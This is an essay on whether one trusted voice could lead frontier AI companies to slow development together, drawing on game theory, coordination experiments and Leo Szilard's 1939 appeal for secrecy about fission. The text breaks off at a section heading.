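# Can one trusted voice get AI developers to hold back together?

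## What voluntary restraint means and why developers hesitate to act alone

Voluntary restraint in artificial intelligence means that a company holds back research, training or release of an AI system although no law requires it to. Physicists and biologists appealed to their own colleagues for similar restraint in the twentieth century. Many such appeals rest on the hope that a statement from someone widely trusted could make rivals hold back together when none would do so alone. AI came closest to a test of that hope on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

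Two months later, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The releases did not obviously break a promise, because endorsing a slower pace does not specify what a company will slow.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate about pausing AI in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. In this report, a pause is a stop to a defined kind of AI training or research, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A moratorium is an agreed or requested stop to a named kind of work, usually temporary. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it entirely, so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more narrowly, as controlling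 when AIs above a set level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction.

### The frontier developers and the gaps between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026 Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) clearly qualify, and Meta probably does. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests into one index, scored Anthropic's best model at 58 on 27 October, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer Claude model reached 65 in November and overtook a newer Gemini.

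The order differs on other measures. On Arena, a site where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the top places in the last week of November, with Meta and Anthropic just behind, according to IT之家's weekly ranking, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model scored 39 points below the leader, which under the usual formula for such scores means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

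In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts only Anthropic and OpenAI at the front and doubts that the others will catch up. If he is right, those two companies could slow progress at the frontier by themselves, at least for a while.

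### What a developer can hold back

A developer can withhold at least four things, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

**Pretraining** is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, raises the obvious objection that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus for Anthropic's share listing partly corroborates the delay, because it had already disclosed one of "more than a month" and a false statement there carries legal risk.

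**Research into capabilities** means the experiments a company runs to learn how to make its models better. Outsiders see almost none of this work, and even insiders find it hard to separate from safety research. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) unusual access, letting them review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

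**Using a model to build its successor** matters because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable one. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Alignment work (making AI systems act in line with human intent) and security work are exempt. The company decides which work qualifies for the exemption, and it has not said who will check.

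Withholding a model from **public release** is the easiest form of restraint to observe, because customers know whether they have access. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June 2026, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. But a company can still use a withheld model internally, including to build the next one.

So the restraint that rivals can verify most easily slows the race least. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company, could in principle report on all four. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

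### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is its usual name, but that name may be wrong, and the difference matters a good deal.

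In this example, developers A and B each choose either to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, safety and everything else it cares about. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

A does better by matching B's choice, getting 8 rather than 6 if B restrains and 4 rather than 0 if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. The outcome is stable if both players restrain or if both race, and both prefer the first.

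A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint brings A an average of 8*p*, while racing brings 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Restraint is better on average when 8*p* is larger than 4 + 2*p*, which happens when *p* is above two thirds. A developer can therefore sincerely want a joint slowdown and still race because it thinks its rival is only 50% likely to join.

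If a developer that races while its rival restrains gets 10 instead of 6, A does better by racing whatever B does (10 against 8 if B restrains, and 4 against 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 4, though both would have got 8 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't fix it because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

A developer that holds back alone gets 0 in both games, so the employees' complaint about competitive pressure fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma and doesn't justify the Axios label. In the stag hunt, a trusted voice only has to convince each developer that the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, but it would have to change what the developers get, or what they think they get, in the prisoner's dilemma.

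The 0 is open to dispute. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company recovers some of what it gives up, because recruits choose it for its safety practices and tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt the same practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top". This effect probably reduces the penalty for modest measures, but it is less clear that it would make up for losing a lead.

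Real developers also interact repeatedly, which a single table leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once capabilities run ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain lasting joint pacing. When it is intermediate, joint pacing and perpetual racing are both equilibria (patterns from which neither firm gains by departing alone), much as in the stag hunt. When it is high, joint pacing is still an equilibrium, but perpetual racing by both firms is not.

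One of their worked examples falls in this middle range. A firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, while the rival never slows. The leader earns 0.3396 on their scale, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race.

Fudenberg and Koh also show how firms could hold each other to a slower pace. Each firm keeps pacing as long as the other has done so, and races forever after any breach. This threat works only if a breach is detected soon enough. When a company keeps its models hidden for some time before deployment, it can cheat and build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing fails once this delay passes a certain length. This is why it matters that outsiders can see releases but not training runs.

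### Why developers may disagree about the game

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how dangerous they believe AI to be. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates where one becomes the other. Suppose a developer gains and loses nothing if nobody builds superintelligence. A developer that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control of the system and loses *D* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *q*. Building while the rival holds back is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This falls below zero, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, when *q* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 per cent for a developer that thinks the loss would be as large as the gain, and 10 per cent for one that thinks the loss would be nine times as large.

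The formula shifts the disagreement to *W*. One commenter on the essay objected that powerful people might value winning enormously because it could let them live more or less forever. Market rewards also encourage racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

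Developers also differ on whether a company that is behind would stop. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and if real companies behave like the players, a leader has reason to doubt that a laggard will stop too. The same worry came up in the 2023 debate, when Astral Codex Ten reported the argument that a pause binds the companies that care most about safety and lets the rest catch up. Leaders also feel pressure to keep going. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, attributes to the company the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A developer that believes this has a safety reason to stay ahead as well as a commercial one.

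A developer might also prefer a race to joint restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. In any single round of the experiment on falling behind, two unsafe players got 2 each and two safe players only 1. Over the whole game, however, disaster could wipe out the unsafe players' winnings. Two safe players could expect 59 in total, and two unsafe ones 68 multiplied by their chance of surviving, so joint safety had the higher expected total once the risk of disaster passed about 13 per cent. A company that looks one quarter ahead might therefore prefer a race, while one that looks ten years ahead might prefer joint restraint.

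Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and thezvi wants him to say whether he would want one that included all relevant parties. If he would not, promises from rivals wouldn't make him want a pause. Pacing could still be a stag hunt for him, in that he might prefer to slow down if rivals did too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, similarly classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. It seems quite likely that the same companies could agree to let in evaluators but fail to agree on a training limit.

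### Three kinds of voice

An outside authority, such as a scientist with no stake in any of the companies, can change minds about the danger, which could lower the 10 in the table towards 6. But an outsider cannot make commitments for a developer, and usually knows less than the developers do about what is happening inside their companies.

A group can speak through one text, as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and others did by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. This is directly relevant to *p*. But the signatures don't bind any company, and the signatories ask the US government to support the development of tools for pacing without asking any company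 to slow down now.

The third voice is a competitor who speaks first. Unlike the other two, it can back its words with its own conduct, and rivals know that it understands what holding back involves. They also have reason to suspect its motives. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion could easily bear the rules Amodei wants, while a smaller lab trying to reach the frontier would struggle under them. Yet Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

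## How one public voice could change what many companies do

In the stag hunt described above, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A public voice could turn a race into joint restraint without changing any payoffs, if it raised each developer's estimate above that threshold.

Holding back together gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose there are five developers, and restraint is worth 8 to a developer if all four rivals hold back but 0 if any of them races. Racing is worth 6 or 4, as before. The threshold is still two thirds, but it now applies to the probability that all four rivals hold back. If each holds back with probability 0.9, independently of the others, that probability is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, which is just below the threshold, so a developer that is 90 per cent confident in each rival would still race. The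 probability for each rival would have to be about 0.904.

The required likelihood is much lower if one rival not holding back does no harm. If restraint is worth 8 whenever at least three of the four rivals hold back, each needs to be only about 71 per cent likely to do so.

It also drops if the rivals' choices are linked. Suppose each of the four is 70 per cent likely to hold back. If they decide independently, all four hold back only 24 per cent of the time. If they all follow or all ignore the same speech, all four hold back 70 per cent of the time, which is enough. So a voice could work by making the companies move together, even if it made no single company more likely to hold back.

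In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, so a public voice cannot get developers to hold back just by changing what they expect of each other.

### Focal points and common knowledge

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station had no advantage as a meeting place, but people picked it because they expected the other person to pick it. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

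A speech can create a focal point only if listeners can tell exactly what the speaker is proposing. If the speaker just says "slow down," five companies that all mean to comply might do five different things, and each might look to the others like it is cheating. A fixed rule, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, is much easier for companies to converge on, whatever its merits as a safety measure.

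Listeners also need to know that the others heard. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies and mass advertising work largely by creating common knowledge. One of his examples is the advertisement that introduced Apple's Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with other computers, so it was a better purchase if many other people bought one. Each viewer knew that millions of others were watching too.

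An appeal works only if each company that hears it is sure enough that the others heard it too. Suppose a scientist emails an appeal to each developer separately, and each has a 90 per cent chance of reading it. A company that misses the email doesn't know it was sent, and keeps racing. With two developers, a company that reads the appeal thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other did too. That is above two thirds, so both can act on the appeal although neither is sure that the other saw it. With five developers, the chance that all four others read it is 0.656 again, which is below two thirds, so the appeal fails. The scientist could solve this by reading the appeal aloud to all five in one room.

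Experiments fit this picture fairly well. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports a test in a stag hunt where reaching the better joint outcome required the riskier choice, as in the developers' table. Without a recommendation, most players failed to reach that outcome. With one, most always reached it, and it made no difference whether the recommendation was common knowledge or only almost common knowledge.

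Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You better play 7*, had people play a similar game in pairs for thirteen rounds, with a new random partner each round. When players were advised to choose the strategy that was best for both, more of them chose it, even when they didn't know whether their partner had received the same advice. The researchers were surprised that pairs coordinated more often when each player merely knew that the other had the advice than when it was common knowledge.

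Publicity seems to matter more in larger groups. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) had one set of players leave advice for the next in a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's pay. Advice worked best when the experimenters gave it to the whole group and read it aloud. But *How effective is advice from interested parties* (Kuang, Weber and Dana, 2007) reports that in an earlier version of that study only about 43 per cent of players followed advice to choose the best joint outcome.

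With perhaps five companies involved, John Schulman's hope that a joint statement would create common knowledge was reasonable. But common knowledge of a text is weaker than common knowledge of an intention. Every frontier developer knows what Amodei wrote in September 2026 and knows that the others know it, but none of them can tell from that what the others will do.

### Recommendations that people want to follow

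In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann described how an outsider with no power over people can coordinate them. The outsider draws a plan at random from a list that everyone knows and tells each person only their own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if each person prefers to follow their part when the others follow theirs.

Duffy and Feltovich tested the idea with the game of Chicken in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010). Each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both get nothing if both defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

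| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Defect** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, players who cannot tell each other apart have an equilibrium in which each defects at random 40 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 5.4. A mediator could instead choose with equal probability among three plans (both cooperate, only the first defects, or only the second defects) and tell each player only its own part. A player told to cooperate knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to cooperate or defect, so cooperating is worth 5 on average (half of 7 + 3) and defecting 4.5 (half of 9 + 0). A player told to defect knows that the other was told to cooperate, and gets 9 by obeying and 7 by disobeying. Each player therefore does better by obeying if it expects the other to obey, and the average payoff rises to 6.33.

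The experiment used 192 people, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh. Each played 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in 20 of them. Each group received one of four kinds of recommendation, and participants were told they didn't have to follow it.

| Recommendation | Average payoff if both always obey | Is obeying best if the other obeys? | Share obeyed | Share expected from players ignoring it |
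|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** (the three plans above) | 6.33 | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| **Coin toss** (one defects, chosen at random) | 6 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| **Bad** (one or both defect) | 4.8 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
| **Very good** (both cooperate, 80% of the time) | 6.8 | Not when told to cooperate | 60% | 58% |

The last row matters most for AI companies because it is probably the closest laboratory counterpart to a call for restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would have earned the most by following the "very good" recommendation, but players followed it hardly more often than if they had ignored it. This was because a player told to cooperate could be eight-ninths sure that the other had been told the same, which made obeying worth about 6.6 and defecting worth 8. Players learned to disregard the recommendation, and by the last five rounds they obeyed it only 51 per cent of the time.

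*Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) offers similar evidence. People in groups of four could contribute to a common pot that benefited everyone, and a non-binding message assigned each of them a contribution. Such messages can help, but it was difficult to get players to follow the assignment that would have been best for the group and equal for all.

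People also didn't reliably follow the "bad" recommendation, even though following it was the best reply to a partner who did. It would have left them with less than they could get without a recommendation. To be followed, a public voice apparently has to recommend something that companies would stick to and that is better for them than the race they are already in.

Even with the good recommendation, players earned an average of 5.44, compared with 5.39 without any recommendation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They ignored about a quarter of the recommendations, so both members of a pair followed them only 53 per cent of the time.

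*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, an experiment with a similar game, identifies one reason people ignore advice that pays. Players were reluctant to follow some recommendations when they played other people, but they followed them when they played robots programmed always to obey. This held even when another person collected the robot's earnings, so generosity or spite towards the opponent does not explain the difference. The players doubted that other people would obey. If companies behave the same way, persuading each of them that restraint is wise achieves little until each also sees that the others are persuaded.

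### Public signals and cascades

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed why a public statement can influence people more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a developer has two equally reliable estimates of how dangerous its next model is, one from its own tests and one from a speech that everyone heard. If the developer cares only about being right, it gives them equal weight.

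If the developer also wants to be in step with its rivals, the speech has a second use, because it helps the developer predict what they will do much better than the private tests do. Let *r* be the weight the developer puts on being in step, from 0 to 1. In the model's equilibrium, the developer gives the speech a share of 1 / (2 − *r*) of its attention, which is two thirds when *r* is 0.5 and five sixths when *r* is 0.8.

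The same effect can spread a mistake. If a respected person wrongly announces that the danger is small, companies with private evidence to the contrary will give that evidence too little weight, because each expects the others to follow the announcement.

In experiments, people sometimes follow a public recommendation even when it leads to a worse outcome. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, studied advice from the experimenter in games that paid players only if they made the same choice. According to Kuang and colleagues, 48 per cent followed a recommendation to choose an option that paid both players less than another.

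Kuang and colleagues then repeated the test. Two players each chose *a*, *b* or *c*. Each got 6 points if both chose *a*, 5 if both chose *b*, 4 if both chose *c*, and nothing if they differed. Without advice, all 20 players chose *a*. When the experimenter recommended *b*, 9 of 18 players chose it.

This was bad for the players, though it looks like a success for the adviser. With half choosing *a* and half choosing *b*, partners paired at random match only about half the time and earn about 2.75 points on average, compared with 6 when nobody advises them. Advice that only half the audience follows can therefore be worse than no advice. For AI developers, the danger would be a call that persuades the most cautious companies to stop but not the others.

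If some companies hold back, whether others follow depends on which companies are watching which. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), describes a crowd in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

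Five developers could behave in the same way. Suppose their thresholds, the number of other companies that must stop before each one will, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The company with a threshold of 0 stops on its own, and all the others follow. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first company would stop alone. The other four would still be willing to hold back under some conditions, though an observer might wrongly conclude that the industry had no appetite for restraint. A voice that persuaded just one company to move a little sooner could therefore lead all five to stop.

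The process also runs backwards. Suppose all five are holding back and the company with a threshold of 0 stops. The company that needed four others now sees only three, so it stops too. That leaves too few for the company that needed three, and so on until all five are racing. Companies respond only to restraint they can see, so secret restraint cannot start a cascade.

### When listeners believe mere talk

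Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Such statements can still be useful. Two people who want to meet, for example, will normally believe each other about the time and place, because neither gains by lying.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin distinguish two properties that make a promise believable. A promise is self-committing if the speaker will want to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who means to keep it would want the listener to believe it.

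A promise of restraint in the stag hunt passes the first test because a developer whose rival believes the promise and holds back gets 8 by keeping its word and 6 by breaking it. It fails the second test because a developer that has already decided to race also wants its rival to believe the promise, since it gets 6 if the rival holds back and 4 if the rival races. Aumann raised this objection in 1990. It implies that "we will slow down if you do" should carry little information in the game where it could do the most good.

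In the laboratory, people are more trusting than that. In an experiment by Gary Charness (2000), cited by Kuang and colleagues and designed to test Aumann's objection, non-binding messages significantly increased how often players made the choice that was best for both. Farrell had suggested a possible reason in 1988, which is that Aumann's argument is convincing if speakers decide what to do before they speak, but much less so if they decide afterwards. If a chief executive announces a slowdown while the company's plans are still open, the announcement may help settle them.

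A different problem arises when the speaker passes on information about danger. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much a well-informed speaker can convey to a listener with somewhat different interests. Suppose the danger from AI lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and only the speaker knows the true value. The listener wants precautions that match that value, while the speaker wants them 0.1 higher.

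Exact reports cannot be credible, because the speaker would inflate all of them if the listener took them at face value. In the most informative equilibrium, the speaker uses only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The listener responds with precautions of 0.15 to the first and 0.65 to the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true value is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. The speaker therefore prefers the lower message when the value is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so both messages are truthful. Once the difference in interests reaches 0.25, the speaker can convey nothing.

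So a speaker with a stake in the outcome may be able to convince rivals that the danger is serious, but unable to convince them of how serious it is. This makes it harder to agree on the length of a pause, which depends on the degree of danger.

Kuang and colleagues tested directly whether motives matter. They added a third person to their game, who made no choice but earned 5 points if both players chose *b* and nothing otherwise. In the first round of play, the share of players who chose *b* was:

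- 61 per cent with no advice (11 of 18 players)
- 63 per cent when the third person, who stood to gain, recommended it (20 of 32)
- 81 per cent when an outsider with no stake in the result recommended it (26 of 32)

Both players chose *b* in 75 per cent of the groups with a neutral adviser, against 31 per cent with an interested one.

The samples are small, and the difference between 81 and 63 per cent only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, on a one-sided test. In the second round, however, 83 per cent of people who had first played without advice followed the interested adviser. The first-round comparison is cleaner because experience could not have influenced it, but the drop in how many people follow an adviser with a motive may not be very robust.

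If the result does carry over, it suggests that an independent scientist would be better placed than a competitor to call for restraint. But the adviser with a stake in the outcome could only give advice in this experiment, while a competitor can also act.

### Costly acts and leading by example

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it. If developers must pay an entry fee before choosing between restraint and racing, and can stay out and get 0, the payoff table shows how large the fee must be to signal restraint. Racing is the better choice only when *p* is below two thirds, and it then brings at most about 5.33, so no developer would pay 5.5 to enter and then race. Each developer that sees the other pay can therefore infer that the other intends to hold back, and both end up with 8 minus the fee.

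In *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) ran experiments in which a market set the price of the right to play a coordination game. They found that the price conveyed information about which outcome players were aiming for.

AI developers pay no such fee and can't stay out without losing something, so the inference is less clear for them. Whether a delayed training run is a costly signal depends on how much a company that was only pretending it would hold back would lose by delaying. If chips were late or the next model wasn't ready anyway, the company gave up nothing, and rivals should learn nothing from the delay.

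A leader can also reveal what they know by making a sacrifice. Benjamin Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) models a leader who knows more than the followers and persuades them by working hard before they choose how hard to work. Weber's *The Economics of Effective Leadership* (2015) illustrates the model with a boss and a worker who each decide whether to spend the weekend at the office. Weekend work is equally likely to be highly productive, moderately productive or useless, and only the boss knows which.

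On a moderate weekend, the worker and the boss each get 150 if both work and 100 if both relax. But if only one relaxes, that person gets 175 and the other gets 75. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would relax if they knew the facts. On a highly productive weekend, the worker does better by joining the boss, which brings 300, than by staying at home, which brings 250. On a useless weekend, the boss gains nothing by going in.

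Now the boss goes in first. The worker infers that the weekend isn't useless and that the other two possibilities are equally likely. Working is worth 225 on average (the average of 300 and 150) and relaxing is worth 212.5 (the average of 250 and 175), so the worker goes in. Knowing this, the boss goes in on moderate weekends too, and both get 150 instead of 100.

Weber reports that Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested this with real payments in a 2007 experiment. Workers who didn't know how productive the work was followed a working boss 81 per cent of the time, while those who knew did so a third of the time. When productivity was moderate, uninformed workers worked 64 per cent of the time and informed ones very little.

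Leading by example can therefore work even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only because the follower doesn't know it is in one. A company that halts a training run after finding something alarming may persuade others that the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile for them whatever their rivals do. That should work best on those who know less than the company does, such as governments, investors and developers some way behind. OpenAI and Google train models about as capable as Anthropic's and can run their own tests, so they look more like the informed workers.

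The model also implies that the leader loses influence if it publishes everything it knows about the danger. Followers then learn nothing more from its example and go back to the choice they would make from the facts alone. But publishing evidence that it has stopped increases the leader's influence, because followers can only infer something from an act they can see.

### Leaders in small and large groups

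In *The Illusion of Leadership*, Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001) tested speeches in a weak-link game, where the lowest effort in the group sets the result for everyone. They compared groups of two with groups of about ten. After the first two rounds, a randomly chosen member urged the others to make the choice best for all.

Effort rose after the speech in both small and large groups. The increase lasted in the small groups, but effort fell again in the large ones. Group size mattered far more than anything the leader said.

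The calculation at the start of this section suggests why. In Weber's illustration of the game, full effort pays 200 if everyone makes it and nothing if someone makes none, while making no effort always pays 100. If others make either full effort or none, full effort is worthwhile when there is more than a 50 per cent chance that they all make it. That requires about 50 per cent confidence in one partner in a pair, but about 93 per cent confidence in each of the other nine people in a group of ten. A speech that raises confidence in each person from 40 to 80 per cent would therefore make full effort worthwhile in a pair but not in a group of ten. The number of frontier developers falls between these sizes, but if Alberto is right that only two companies count, the easier case of the pair applies.

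One speech may also be too weak a test. Weber describes a later experiment of 18 rounds, designed so that groups almost always failed in the first six. Some groups then received higher pay for higher effort. Their effort jumped to about 60 per cent of the maximum but later settled at around 20 per cent. In other groups, pay stayed the same and a randomly chosen leader sent a message before each of the remaining twelve rounds. Weber concludes from this research as a whole that words sometimes have as much effect as financial incentives, or more. If so, repeating the same request month after month might work even if a single essay does not.

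These experiments are limited evidence about companies, because the players were mostly students and the sums were tiny. Duffy and Feltovich paid about $15 for a session of up to an hour, and following the inferior advice in Kuang and colleagues' game cost a matched player 50 cents. People may well take a stranger's advice at that price and refuse it when billions of dollars are at stake, so the percentages should not be applied to companies.

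In some ways, coordination was also easier in the laboratory than it is for AI developers. Players could see the payoffs, knew exactly what each choice meant and, in the repeated games, saw the results of each round. Developers disagree about the payoffs and cannot see each other's training runs. In other ways, coordination was harder in the laboratory, because Duffy and Feltovich's players met a different anonymous opponent each round and could not talk, whereas chief executives know each other, can talk for months and have reputations to protect.

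The results that depend on incentives are probably the most likely to transfer to companies. If students learn within 20 rounds to ignore advice that works against their own interest, companies with large strategy departments would probably learn at least as quickly. The results that depend on goodwill or deference, such as the extra influence of a neutral adviser, seem less likely to transfer.

Right after the speeches in the leadership experiment, participants in small and large groups rated their leaders about equally. By the end, those in the successful small groups rated their leaders almost 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale, and members of the large groups were more willing to pay to replace theirs. Weber and colleagues had picked the leaders at random, so the difference in ratings reflected group size. This finding also has support from outside the laboratory.

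Weber cites similar patterns in American politics and business, where voters reward state governors for changes in the oil price, which governors do not control, and oil executives' pay varies with it. People may likewise credit a scientist for a moratorium that held because few laboratories were involved, or blame a scientist for a failed call when too many laboratories were involved for it to succeed.

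## Leo Szilard's appeal for secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. The attempt failed within weeks, but a second one succeeded in the United States the following year.

The idea came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution in 1933 and was living in New York without a job. He had worried for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron splits an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves (Spencer Weart, *Scientists with a Secret*, 1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and secrecy was alien to science. They also suspected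 him of wanting money because he had patented the chain reaction.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If fission released enough neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. He wanted to keep any such finding from the Germans and approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, whose first response was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and called it remote, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

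Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing, but he wanted the research to go faster, and he borrowed $2,000 to rent radium for his own experiment. A physicist who stopped publishing risked losing credit for a discovery but still had the discovery itself. A frontier developer gives up much more by halting a training run.

### The approach to Paris

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few able to detect neutrons from fission. Their surviving correspondence shows that his request was tentative. Szilard wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep results about these neutrons out of the journals, but had reached no conclusion. He said he might send a cable in some weeks, and that the letter would help Joliot-Curie understand it.

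Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but didn't mention secrecy, so the French now knew they had a competitor and had good reason to expect him to publish. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of secrecy. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

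Szilard's and Fermi's groups had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

When Fermi heard about the French paper, he thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought Columbia could put pressure on Joliot by withholding its results even while he published his, because Columbia would see Joliot's work but he would not see Columbia's. The two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

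While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends looked for allies. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled his close friend Halban with a more definite plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

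The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. Niels Bohr, Denmark's most eminent physicist, agreed to go along, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too. The main thing still missing was an answer from Paris.

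### Why Joliot refused

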